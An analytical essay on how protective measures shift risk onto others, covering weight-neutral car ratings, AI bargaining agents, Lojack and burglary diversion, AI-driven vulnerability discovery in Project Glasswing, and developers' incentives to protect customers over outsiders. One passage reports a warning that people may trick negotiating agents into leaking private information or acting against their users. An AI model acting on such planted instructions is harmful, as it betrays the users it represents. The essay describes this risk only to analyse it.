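Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, write that there is "very limited evidence that this feedback loop exists in practice". People choose their vehicles for many reasons, which makes it hard to isolate their response to what others drive. Duong and Scott therefore studied one channel, safety ratings. IIHS's barrier-test ratings are weight-neutral, meaning that extra weight doesn't improve a vehicle's rating, and the paper estimates what would happen if it did.

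Duong and Scott first needed to know how much ratings influence buyers. Safe models may sell well for other reasons, such as general quality, so they used changes in the rules for the institute's Top Safety Pick award. The award draws on up to eight tests, and the requirements change in most years. Headlights didn't count in 2017, for example, but in 2018 a winner needed at least an "acceptable" headlight rating. The same test results can therefore earn the award in one year but not in another. Holding test results constant, they found that an award raised a model's sales in Texas by about 11%, though the data fit anything from almost no increase to 22%.

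The next step was to express weight in terms of awards. In two-vehicle crashes in Texas, 1,000 extra pounds in the opposing vehicle raised the chance of a death by 0.034 percentage points, or about 31% of the average. An award lowered it by 0.018 points, or about 16%. (The paper's text gives 0.18 points and 160%, which is impossible, but its tables and later calculations use the smaller figure.) By this measure, 1,000 pounds protects a vehicle's occupants nearly as much as two awards. If ratings counted weight, a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier would therefore sell about 21% more (0.11 × 0.034/0.018), on top of whatever buyers already pay for size.

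That increase doesn't depend on what other people drive, so it would not be an arms race on its own. The feedback comes from the curve Duong and Scott fitted, on which an extra pound removes more risk from a vehicle that is lighter than the one it hits. Ratings that counted weight would raise sales of a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier by about 20% if the fleet averaged 3,800 pounds, and by about 25% if it averaged 4,300. Given how widely new vehicles vary in weight, they estimate that buyers would choose vehicles 7 pounds heavier for every 100-pound rise in the average.

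Those 7 pounds would raise the average again, leading buyers to add about another half a pound, and so on. An initial increase of 100 pounds would end as 100/(1 − 0.07), or about 107.5 pounds, a multiplier of roughly 1.08. This is a weak race, and it may not exist at all, since the statistical error allows for a response anywhere from 2 pounds fewer to 17 pounds more. Whether there is any feedback also depends partly on the chosen curve, although Duong and Scott found a similar effect when they estimated it without one. But buyers may also respond directly to the vehicles they see around them, not only to ratings.

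Duong and Scott also estimate that the new ratings would make the average vehicle nearly 300 pounds heavier. They get this figure by applying the 7% to the vehicle's entire weight rather than to a change in weight, which assumes that buyers would respond the same way at every fleet weight down to zero.

Duong and Scott conclude that more accurate ratings could make the roads worse. If every vehicle gained the same weight, nobody would have an advantage and the effects on deaths would roughly cancel out, but the heavier vehicles would cost more to run, pollute more and wear out the roads. Americans replace only about 5.6% of their vehicles each year, however, so new vehicles would remain heavier than the older ones they hit. Duong and Scott put the cost of the additional deaths in those older vehicles at $213 million a year, or about 20 deaths at the $10.7 million they assign to each life.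 Under other assumptions about how quickly people replace vehicles, the cost ranges from $174 million to $363 million. These figures rely on the same treatment of the 7% as the 300-pound figure, and they leave out the lives saved in the new vehicles. After about 17 years, a vehicle that was once heavier than average would be lighter than average, and its occupants would be at greater risk.

There is still a case for telling buyers about weight. Someone choosing a very small car may think its good rating means it will protect them in a crash with an SUV. Duong and Scott also assume that an extra pound protects a vehicle's owner as much as it endangers others, whatever the vehicle, but the IIHS figures for newer vehicles suggest otherwise. If those figures are right, ratings that moved buyers out of the lightest cars could save lives, and the harm would come from buyers who moved into the heaviest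 trucks.

### AI agents that bargain for their users

People are also beginning to use AI agents against each other, though more over money than physical safety. When a buyer's agent haggles with a seller, the seller is an outsider because they didn't buy that agent, even if they have one of their own. Whether this becomes an arms race depends on whether one side gains more from a better agent when the other side also has one.

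In December 2025, the AI developer Anthropic had its Claude models trade belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the actual goods. In two parallel versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The average price was about $20. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying.

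Each side's gain comes at the other's expense, but pursuing these gains can still waste money. Suppose the better agent costs $1 per deal. A seller who upgrades alone comes out $1.68 ahead, and a buyer who does so comes out $1.45 ahead. If both upgrade, they spend $2 between them and the price rises by only 23 cents, which leaves the seller 77 cents and the buyer $1.23 worse off than when both had the weaker agent.

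This is a prisoner's dilemma but not yet an arms race, because the calculation assumes that a better agent is worth the same whichever agent it faces. One comparison in Anthropic's figures suggests that it isn't. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, and that $5.55 difference is more than twice as large as $2.45. But the agents weren't trading the same items in both cases, so the difference may not come from the agents.

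When two sides are only dividing a fixed sum, feedback cannot push both of them forward. The table gives invented prices for one item.

| | Buyer has a weak agent | Buyer has a strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has a weak agent | $100 | $98 |
| Seller has a strong agent | $106 | $101 |

Upgrading saves the buyer $2 if the seller has a weak agent and $5 if the seller has a strong one, so the seller's upgrade gives the buyer more reason to upgrade. But the buyer's upgrade gives the seller less reason to, because it cuts the seller's gain from upgrading from $6 to $3. When one side's gain is the other's loss, a seller's upgrade that raises the buyer's gain from upgrading means that the buyer's upgrade must lower the seller's gain by the same amount. Drivers don't face this limit, because the total number of deaths isn't fixed.

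Figures from Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, allow a rough check of whether a better agent helps a buyer more when the seller's agent is also better. They had AI agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate, using models that are now old. When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, a buyer using GPT-3.5 got an average discount of 3.0% and a buyer using DeepSeek-R1 got 6.1%, a gain of 3.1 percentage points. When the seller used GPT-3.5, the best and worst of nine buyer models were only 2.6 points apart. The benefit of a better agent therefore seems slightly larger against a stronger seller, but the two comparisons cover different sets of negotiations and the difference is small.

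The seller's choice of agent mattered more than the buyer's. Compared with negotiations in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, buyers with weaker agents paid 1–2% more, while sellers with weaker agents received 7–14% less. Sellers may therefore have more reason to upgrade than buyers. Zhu and colleagues worry that people who bargain with small models on their own devices will steadily lose money to large companies with stronger models.

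Not every loss in these markets was a transfer. Some agents wasted computing by haggling after the seller had named a final price, until they reached the limit of 30 rounds. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases. A purchase the user can't afford may do harm, but the cause is a faulty agent, not competition between agents. Better agents can also create value by finding deals that both sides want. In Anthropic's market, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Both parties gained if those deals would not otherwise have happened, but if Opus beat a colleague's agent to the same item, the colleague lost.

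An arms race also requires people to notice that they are behind. Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning balanced, and the ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Shoppers who can't tell that they are losing a few dollars have little reason to pay for a better agent. A merchant with thousands of sales could measure the difference, and a company selling agents could advertise it.

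Anthropic's market was also a friendly one among colleagues. Anthropic warns that in commercial markets, people may try to trick each other's agents into revealing private information or acting against their users' wishes. This would do real harm, and defending against it would also cost money.

### Job applications and contested claims

Nagler mentions expensive interview suits, which make applicants without one look worse as more people wear them. AI-written job applications could have the same effect. Suppose 100 people compete for 10 jobs, and one of them pays $20 for an agent that writes better applications. This transfers some of the other 99 applicants' chances to that person. If all 100 pay, they spend $2,000 in total, and still only 10 of them get jobs. The total cost rises further if an employer buys software to sort through the longer and more numerous applications.

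Whether each new user puts more pressure on the rest depends on how employers react. If most letters are polished, an employer may take a plain one as a sign of carelessness, and the remaining applicants will need an agent to keep up. But employers may instead start to ignore letters, in which case a polished one helps less and the race ends by itself. If letters used to show who was suitable, employers would then hire the wrong people more often, and the work lost as a result would be a real harm. Researchers could find out which happens by comparing how much an AI-written application helps when few rivals have one and when many do.

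Contested claims can involve all three kinds of loss. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay a $1,000 medical bill and the patient's agent appeals. The $1,000 is a transfer whoever wins, but the money both sides spend on the dispute is a cost. The patient's health may suffer if the dispute delays treatment, though a good agent could also prevent that harm by getting a wrongful refusal overturned.

An agent is probably worth more to patients when their insurer has become better at finding grounds to refuse claims. If so, in a dispute over a fixed sum, patients' agents would make the insurer's next upgrade less valuable. But cheap agents would also increase the number of disputes by letting people pursue claims they would once have dropped, and the insurer might then need its own agents to answer them. Other policyholders, whom neither side's agents represent, could pay for some of this through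 higher premiums.

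## Security measures that send attackers to other victims

Unlike a heavy car, which injures people directly, a burglar alarm raises a neighbour's risk only if a burglar reacts to it. Diversion occurs when an attacker switches from a visibly protected target to a less protected one, as when a burglar sees an alarm and tries the house next door. General deterrence is a fall in attacks on everyone because attackers can't tell who is protected. For example, burglars who know that many houses have alarms, but not which ones, may break into fewer houses altogether. The same alarm can therefore lead to harm shifting through diversion or shared protection through general deterrence, depending on what burglars know.

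### What a thief can see

*Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) models the difference in a world of identical households, identical thieves and no police. Each household spends x on precautions, and a thief who gets in takes s(x), which falls as x rises. Thieves keep breaking into houses until the effort of one more break-in equals what it yields. Households' precautions therefore determine how many break-ins there are, and so the chance p that a thief enters any given house. Each household chooses x to minimise its expected loss plus its spending, p·s(x) + x.

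A safe is a hidden precaution, so a thief chooses a house without knowing whether it has one. One household among thousands also doesn't noticeably change how profitable burglary is. The household therefore treats its probability of being burgled, p, as fixed and considers only how much the safe reduces what a thief would take. It stops spending when another dollar of precautions saves exactly a dollar of expected loss, which happens when −p·s′(x) = 1.

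But if every household bought a safe, burglary would pay less and p would fall for everyone. Victims acting together would take this deterrence into account and keep spending until −p·s′(x) − p′(x)·s(x) = 1. Because deterrence always adds to the benefit of a precaution, households acting alone buy fewer hidden precautions than would be best for victims as a group.

Iron bars on a window are visible, so they also lower p, the household's own chance of being targeted, by sending the thief elsewhere. The household counts that benefit in full, although it raises the risk to its neighbours, and still ignores how its bars help deter theft in general. Shavell proves that households buy more protection when thieves can see it. They buy too much only if the diversion effect is larger than the deterrence they ignore.

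Suppose burglars in a town of 1,000 houses break into 100 houses a year and take $2,000 per break-in, so the average household loses $200 a year. A device would halve what they can take from a house. If every house had one, burglary would be less profitable, so break-ins would fall to 60 a year and the average loss would fall to $60.

If the device costs $120 a year and is hidden, a household that buys one alone saves only $100, so nobody buys it. Yet if everyone bought one, each household would bear $180 in burglary losses and the device's price, instead of $200 in losses without it. If the device is visible and burglars avoid any house that has one, a lone buyer saves the whole $200 for $120. Soon every house has the device, since a house without one would attract all the burglars, and each household is $20 better off than before. Households buy the device to divert burglars, but they end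 up better off because total losses fall when everyone has it. At a price of $160, a lone buyer still comes out $40 ahead, but once everyone has bought the device, each household bears $220, which is $20 worse than having no devices.

Diversion gets stronger as thieves get better at judging protection. If they could judge it perfectly, they would never burgle a house with slightly more protection than the rest, so every household would want to outdo the others. Shavell shows that this competition could end only when protection is high enough to stop all theft, and it might not end even then, because a household might be better off paying for no protection. In a related model, Hotte and Van Ypersele, in *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, find that visible protection always imposes a cost on other people, while hidden protection deters thieves everywhere.

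People can also make a hidden precaution visible. Shavell's example is a sticker on a car window announcing an alarm. Owners have a reason to display one even if the only effect is to send thieves to another car. The sticker works as long as only people with the alarm can get it. Otherwise, everyone would put one up and thieves would learn to ignore them.

So far, stolen property has counted as a loss. When judging what is best for society, Shavell treats it as a transfer, because the thief gains what the victim loses. He counts only the money spent on precautions and the effort spent on stealing. On that measure the $120 device is a waste, even though it leaves the victims better off, because it saves only $40 to $80 worth of thieves' effort per household. The last burglary took a thief about $2,000 worth of effort before the devices and about $1,000 afterwards, so the 40 burglaries that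 no longer happen would each have taken between $1,000 and $2,000. Few people would give a thief's gains equal weight, and many thefts do more harm than a simple transfer would. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) reports that more than half of vehicle thefts in Mexico take place at gunpoint.

### One device, hidden and advertised

Lojack is a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards, hidden inside a car. In the United States, police switched it on remotely after the owner reported a theft and followed the signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that owners recovered 95% of stolen cars with the device, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars. The average loss from a theft was about $1,000 with Lojack and $4,000 without it.

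Nothing on the outside of an American car showed that it had Lojack, so buying the device did not make that particular car less likely to be stolen. Any fall in thefts benefited car owners in general. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that Lojack's presence was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller one in the rest of the state, with little change in other crimes. NBER reports that every three devices installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year. Thieves who took a car with Lojack were three times as likely to be arrested, and in Los Angeles the signals led police to 53 "chop shops", which break up stolen cars for parts.

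Lojack buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit. A rough calculation with NBER's figures shows why. If a car has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, Lojack saves its owner 2% of $3,000, or $60. The third of a theft that the device prevents elsewhere saves other people about $1,300. The owner's share is about 4%, and less if the owner has theft insurance, because the insurer keeps most of the $60. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas one more device benefited society by up to 15 times its cost. Some insurers offered discounts for Lojack, but these were far too small to make up the difference.

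In Mexico, Ford got exclusive use of Lojack and installed it free in certain new models in four states, which include the Mexico City and Guadalajara areas. The programme began with the Windstar minivan in 2001 and grew to nine models. The device was still concealed inside the car, but dealers advertised which models had it, so a thief could now recognise a protected car by its make and model.

Gonzalez-Navarro used thefts reported to Mexican insurers from 1999 to 2004, broken down by state, model, year of sale and year of theft. The study compares the risk of theft before and after the programme began, allowing for each state's trend. The table gives the study's estimates of thefts per year, with 95% ranges calculated from its margins of error.

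| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford models with Lojack, in the four states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| The same models in other states, without Lojack | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

Thefts of the protected Fords fell by 48%. In states without Lojack, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, an increase equal to about 18% of the thefts prevented. These figures supersede those in a working paper, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), which put the fall at about 55% and concluded that thefts in neighbouring states had replaced most of those prevented. The published version uses a shorter period, fewer models and a different statistical method. As with White's estimates for light trucks, the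 revision changed the size of the effect more than its direction.

The rise in other states was concentrated in the nearest ones, within 320 kilometres, where the risk of theft rose by 156%. The estimated increase stayed the same when Gonzalez-Navarro used the most distant states as a comparison group, which removes any nationwide change in how much thieves wanted each model. Both results make another cause, such as growing demand for parts from these particular Fords, less likely. Thieves who supply parts for a Windstar need a Windstar, so it makes sense that they would look for one in the next state instead of taking another make.

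The study found no clear diversion to other models but could not rule it out. There were so many more thefts of other models that the ranges in the table allow for an increase in those thefts large enough to cancel the whole fall of 119. They also allow for a decrease, which would make the total fall much larger and mean that owners of other cars benefited too.

General deterrence also appeared among the protected Fords. The tracking service was free for a year and then cost about $100 annually, which only 60% of owners paid. Thieves couldn't tell which owners had let the service lapse. The risk of theft was 51% lower in a car's first year and still 44% lower in its second, so the 40% of owners who didn't pay got nearly the same protection from theft as those who did.

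### What the comparison leaves open

The two studies show that the same device can help people who don't have it in one setting and endanger some of them in another. They don't isolate the effect of thieves knowing which cars have it. In the United States, only about 2% of cars had Lojack where it was available, whereas in Mexico every new car of the chosen models had it. The countries also differed in their police and their markets for stolen parts. And because Lojack was available in some Mexican states but not others, thieves could choose where to steal, whether or not they could identify individual cars with the device.

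A better test would change only what thieves know. Something close to this happened in Mexico after Ford ended the programme in 2006. Lojack's distributor began selling to any car owner and extended the service to every state, so thieves could no longer tell from a car's model whether it had the device. Gonzalez-Navarro expected theft to fall more generally as a result, but the study's data end in 2004.

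Even with diversion, the Mexican programme led to 97 fewer thefts a year overall, assuming that only thefts of the same models moved elsewhere. Car owners as a whole were better off, but those in nearby states were worse off, and nothing in the arrangement compensated them.

Ford's experience also casts some doubt on the idea that companies profit from visibly protecting their customers. Its executives said they wanted to sell more cars, not reduce theft, but Gonzalez-Navarro found no increase in the protected models' market share, and Ford dropped the programme to cut costs. The American approach did more for outsiders but gave customers little reason to buy the device. Ford's advertised programme put the device in more cars, but only because Ford was paying for it.

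### When protection attracts thieves, or moves crime usefully

A burglar may take a visible camera as a sign that a house contains valuables. *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information* (Baumann and Friehe, 2012) models thieves who can see whether a house has protection but not what is inside. Suppose unprotected houses contain $1,000 on average and a burglar gets away with 80% of it, while protected houses contain $4,000 and a burglar gets away with 30%. A burglar then gets $1,200 from a protected house and $800 from an unprotected one, so the cameras attract burglars. Homeowners who expect this may buy too little protection, even though their cameras would draw burglars away from other people.

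Baumann and Friehe cite American figures of 32.8 burglaries per thousand households earning $15,000 to $25,000, and 16.7 per thousand households earning $75,000 or more. These figures fit their model, in which richer people buy more protection and lose less to crime. But they would also fit ordinary diversion of burglars from rich households to poor ones, so they can't show how often cameras attract burglars.

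Evidence is mixed on whether security measures displace crime to other victims. Baumann and Friehe cite a federal study in which thefts of cars with marked parts fell while thefts of unmarked cars rose, and research finding that cameras in the Stockholm subway moved crime to the surrounding area. They also cite a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers of many crime-prevention projects, which concluded that displacement was the exception. A thief who finds one target harder may have no equally good alternative, or may steal less. In Mexico, even thieves who wanted a particular model replaced fewer than one in five of the cars they could no longer easily take.

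Moving a crime can also reduce the total harm it does. Mikos (2006), in *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, argues that economists have wrongly assumed that every victim suffers equally. Suppose two people own rings that a thief could sell for $1,000. One owner values the ring at $1,000, but the other inherited it and values it at $5,000. If the owner of the inherited ring spends $500 on a lock and the thief takes the other ring instead, the loss to victims falls by $4,000. Mikos argues that this is common, because people with more to lose tend to buy more protection.

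The argument is weaker where people can't afford protection, as Mikos acknowledges. It also doesn't fit Ford's programme very well, since buyers of a Windstar got Lojack whether or not a theft would have hurt them more than other people. The thief in the example gains nothing extra from taking the inherited ring, but an extortionist gains from a victim's desperation. A hospital that cannot function without its computers is more vulnerable to an attack, and it is also a more attractive target because it may be willing to pay more to get them back.

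### Repairing shared software and hardening one firm

Cyber defence raises the same problem, because when a bank strengthens its own network, an attacker may turn to another bank. But thousands of organisations often run the same code, so fixing a flaw in widely used software makes every organisation that installs the update safer, including those that never heard of the flaw.

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source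 security groups.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Firefox users are Mozilla's customers, but they became safer without buying Mythos or knowing about it.

Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 such projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but some maintainers were so short of time that they asked for fewer reports.

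Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate product, Claude Security, used a less capable model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the 75 includes only serious flaws. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Those volunteers are in a similar position to American Lojack buyers, because other people receive most of the benefit of their work. A $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* in August 2026, subsidizes this kind of shared protection.

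Even a shared repair can leave organisations exposed after a flaw becomes public, until they install the update. Researchers therefore usually wait to publish a flaw until 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a repair becomes available, whichever comes first. Anthropic warns of a risky interim period in which AI finds flaws much faster than people can repair them and install the updates.

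### Who gets the strongest defences

In June 2026, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. For most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Choosing partners this way favours software that many outsiders depend on. It also partly resembles Mikos's argument, because if an attacker gives up on a national water supplier and robs a shop instead, the total harm is probably smaller, even though the shopkeeper is worse off.

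A small clinic or local manufacturer would not have met that standard, although either would benefit from repairs to the software it uses. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It restricted access because the abilities that would help small organisations defend themselves could also help attackers. In June, the company said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release.

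Access widened during the year. In August, business customers of Claude Security gained code scans by the newer Mythos 5. They received the model's findings but could not use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that direct access through Glasswing was still aimed at organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. By October, Anthropic had a separate programme that gave verified security professionals on paid plans three levels of access to models from Mythos 5.1 onwards. An organisation with no security staff would find it harder to use any of these routes, even if it could afford the subscription.

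Outsiders can't easily tell who has this protection. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations that joined in June, which brought the total to about 200. But members can identify themselves, and the telecoms company BT was the first British firm to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026). An announcement like this may reassure customers, and it also works like the sticker on the car window. It is unlikely to attract attackers in the way Baumann and Friehe describe, because they already know that a national telecoms network is valuable.

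### Whether attackers would switch

Hardening diverts an attack only if the attacker will accept another organisation as a substitute. A criminal who wants money may not care which company pays, but a spy who wants one company's designs has no reason to attack another. Similarly, a thief looking for Windstar parts has little use for a different minivan.

Diversion also requires the attacker to have limited time or resources. A burglar can only be in one house at a time, and in Shavell's model each additional break-in costs a thief more than the last. If attacking one more organisation costs almost nothing, an attacker will attack every worthwhile target, so a small firm would be attacked whether or not a large one had improved its defences. By making attacks cheaper, AI could therefore reduce diversion while increasing the total number of attacks.

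A rise in attacks on small organisations would not be enough to show diversion, because cheaper attacks could cause the same rise even if no large company had become harder to attack. Researchers would need to compare unprotected organisations that the same attackers would consider good substitutes for the large companies with unprotected organisations that they would not, before and after the large companies improved their defences. If attackers were being diverted, attacks would rise more among the close substitutes, as thefts of the same Ford models did just across the state border.

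Anthropic's May and June reports on Glasswing make no such comparison. They count flaws found and repaired, but don't measure how many attacks this prevented or whether attackers moved to organisations outside the programme. The prediction that AI-assisted defence will divert attackers is therefore based on theory and on car theft, and the size of the effect is unknown. The list of members is unpublished, which would make the effect harder for independent researchers to measure but may also make it harder for attackers to identify unprotected organisations.

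## Whose safety competition makes AI developers pay for

An organisation that strengthens its own network pays for its own safety. An AI developer decides how much safety to build in for everyone its products affect, including people who aren't its customers. How it divides that effort between customers and others depends partly on whose complaints cost it money.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The paper uses "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls the system. When a company sells an AI product, the customer usually runs it, so direct alignment mostly means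 serving the customer.

In one of their examples, Mark builds a program that recommends posts on a social network and tells it to maximise the time people spend there. The program makes its users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the program too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the same program is causing the same harm but doing what he wants, so only social alignment has failed.

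The market can do more to correct a harm when the operator objects to it, because the operator will then demand a repair or buy a different product. If the operator is content, no such pressure comes from the people who have to live in a more polarised country, since they aren't the ones buying the product. Better direct alignment can even leave them worse off, because a system that follows instructions more faithfully is also more useful to a fraudster.

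Social alignment is also harder to aim for. A developer can ask customers whether a product works, but people disagree about many of society's goals. Korinek and Balwit ask only that AI systems respect the preferences on which people broadly agree. Their standard allows some harm to others, as long as the balance is one that society would choose. The operator may not know about the harm and may have little reason to look for it. Korinek and Balwit write that social alignment "may be an afterthought" for someone whose main aim is a system that does what they want.

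*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, treats this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace, and much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a real person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product.

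### How much a developer spends on each group

An example with invented numbers shows how these incentives work. Suppose spending s on reducing one kind of harm leaves harm of 100/s, so doubling the spending halves the harm. The developer bears only a share k of the remaining harm, through lost sales, refunds, damages or bad publicity, so its total cost is s + 100k/s. Another unit of spending saves it 100k/s², so it stops when that saving falls to 1, which is at s = 10√k.

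A developer that bore all the harm would spend 10 and leave harm of 10, for the lowest possible total of 20. If k is 0.81 for harm to customers, the developer spends 9 on them and leaves harm of about 11, for a total just over 20. If k is 0.04 for harm to outsiders, it spends 2 on them and leaves harm of 50, for a total of 52. The next unit of spending would prevent about 17 of harm to outsiders but only about 1 of harm to customers. The developer spends it on neither group, because neither reduction in harm is worth a full unit to the developer.

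Suppose customers once found it hard to switch, so k for them was 0.25. The developer spent 5 on their safety and left harm of 20. Then rivals appear and switching becomes easy, which raises k for customers to 0.81 and cuts the harm to them from 20 to 11. But k for outsiders is still 0.04, so competition leaves the harm to them at 50.

That changes if the same budget has to cover both groups. A developer may be unable to hire more safety researchers, or may have a fixed number of weeks for testing before a release. Suppose it has 7 units to spend. Its best split is in proportion to the square roots of the two shares, which is 5 to 2 before competition increases and 9 to 2 afterwards. Spending on outsiders falls from 2 to about 1.3, and the harm to them rises from 50 to 79. The developer was already neglecting this harm, and it has now moved some of the researchers working on it to customer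 safety. The harm rises even though no product feature has shifted it onto outsiders.

In the third case, protecting customers directly endangers other people, as making a car heavier does. Suppose the developer can again spend freely, but each unit it spends on customers adds 3 to outsiders' harm. The developer bears 0.04 of that added harm, so a unit of customer protection costs it 1.12 instead of 1. It spends 4.7 on customers when it bears 0.25 of their harm, and 8.5 when it bears 0.81.

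| Situation | Harm to customers as their share rises from 0.25 to 0.81 | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Separate spending on each group | 20 → 11 | 50 → 50 |
| One budget of 7 for both groups | 20 → 17 | 50 → 79 |
| Customer protection adds to outsiders' harm | 21 → 12 | 64 → 76 |

In the last row, the efficient amount to spend on customers is 5, so competition moves the developer from spending slightly too little on them to spending far too much. Customers' harm falls by 9.4, but outsiders' harm rises by 11.3 and the developer spends 3.8 more, for a net loss of 5.7.

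These figures are illustrative and should not be read as estimates. The shares are convenient because they have simple square roots, and real harm may not fall as steadily as 100/s. But the three cases still need different evidence. Showing that competition for customers harms outsiders would require finding either a shared budget that shifted towards customers or a feature that protects customers at other people's expense.

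### Safety along the supply chain

The developer in this example sells directly to the people it might harm, but many AI models reach the public through other companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service. When a traveller asks about cancelling a booking, the chatbot may give unqualified legal advice and damage the agency's reputation.

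The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to pay for. It then bargains separately with each firm over the fee for using the model. The firms can pay for further safety training that uses their own data, and finally they choose how much to sell. The provider bears none of the cost of accidents, but it can charge more for a model that causes fewer.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

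cost = a + b/E^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b reflects how much accidents cost the firm, and β describes how quickly training reduces them. E is the effective amount of safety data. The firm's data counts in full, but the provider's is raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1, because general data is less useful for the firm's task.

When β is 1, b/E has the same form as 100/s in the earlier example, so the firm's best choice is again a square root. It trains until E = √(bA/λ), where λ is the price of a unit of data and A is the amount of profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises by one. A takes the place of the share k, so the firm spends more on preventing accidents when they would reduce its profits more.

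Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, but some of those sales come from its rivals and are no gain to the industry. Tsoy's formulas give a rough idea of the size of this effect. With five firms, β at 1, and moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), each firm aims for about 53% more safety than would maximise their joint profit.

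Even when competing firms invest more in safety than the industry would like, that may not be too much. Tsoy also uses a broader measure, market welfare, which adds the benefit consumers get from the products to the companies' profits. By that measure, two competing firms never invest too much, and five do so only when the similarity of their products is above about 0.59. Neither measure directly includes the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the best level of safety investment for consumers could be higher still.

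Firms that compete invest more in safety than they would if they agreed on a level, but adding competitors can still make products less safe. More rivals leave each firm with fewer sales, and so with less to gain from cutting the cost of accidents. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers the level of safety each firm aims for by about 17%.

The provider's safety training reaches every firm at once, which makes it especially valuable. But the provider has already paid for the training when it bargains over fees, and the firms keep part of the benefit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety than the provider chooses, but each bargains alone. Consider the case where each firm splits the gains equally with the provider, the firms pay by subscription, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms still do some safety training of their own, the provider chooses a quarter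 of the safety level that would maximise joint profit.

Tsoy concludes only that the provider may invest too little, because rivalry between firms can also increase its investment. Firms that want an advantage over their rivals will pay more for a safer model. If they leave all the training to the provider, this can push the provider's investment above the level that would maximise industry profit.

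For outsiders, the important assumption is that accidents enter the model only as losses to the firms, such as a damaged reputation or a regulator's fine. If a travel agency's chatbot helps somebody write fake reviews that ruin a small hotel, and nobody traces them, b does not rise and no one in the chain has a reason to act. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that more training data steadily reduces. The model therefore explains how well a market supplies the kinds of safety that affect firms' profits, but gives no reason to expect the market to supply other kinds.

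### What customers will pay for

Some people in the industry expect markets to do better than this. WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Anthropic's president as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'". In her view, publishing a model's limits and the ways people have got past its safeguards, like publishing a car's crash tests, gives buyers confidence and makes other companies meet the same standard. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that her brother Dario, the company's chief executive, had earlier worried that market incentives could undermine safety.

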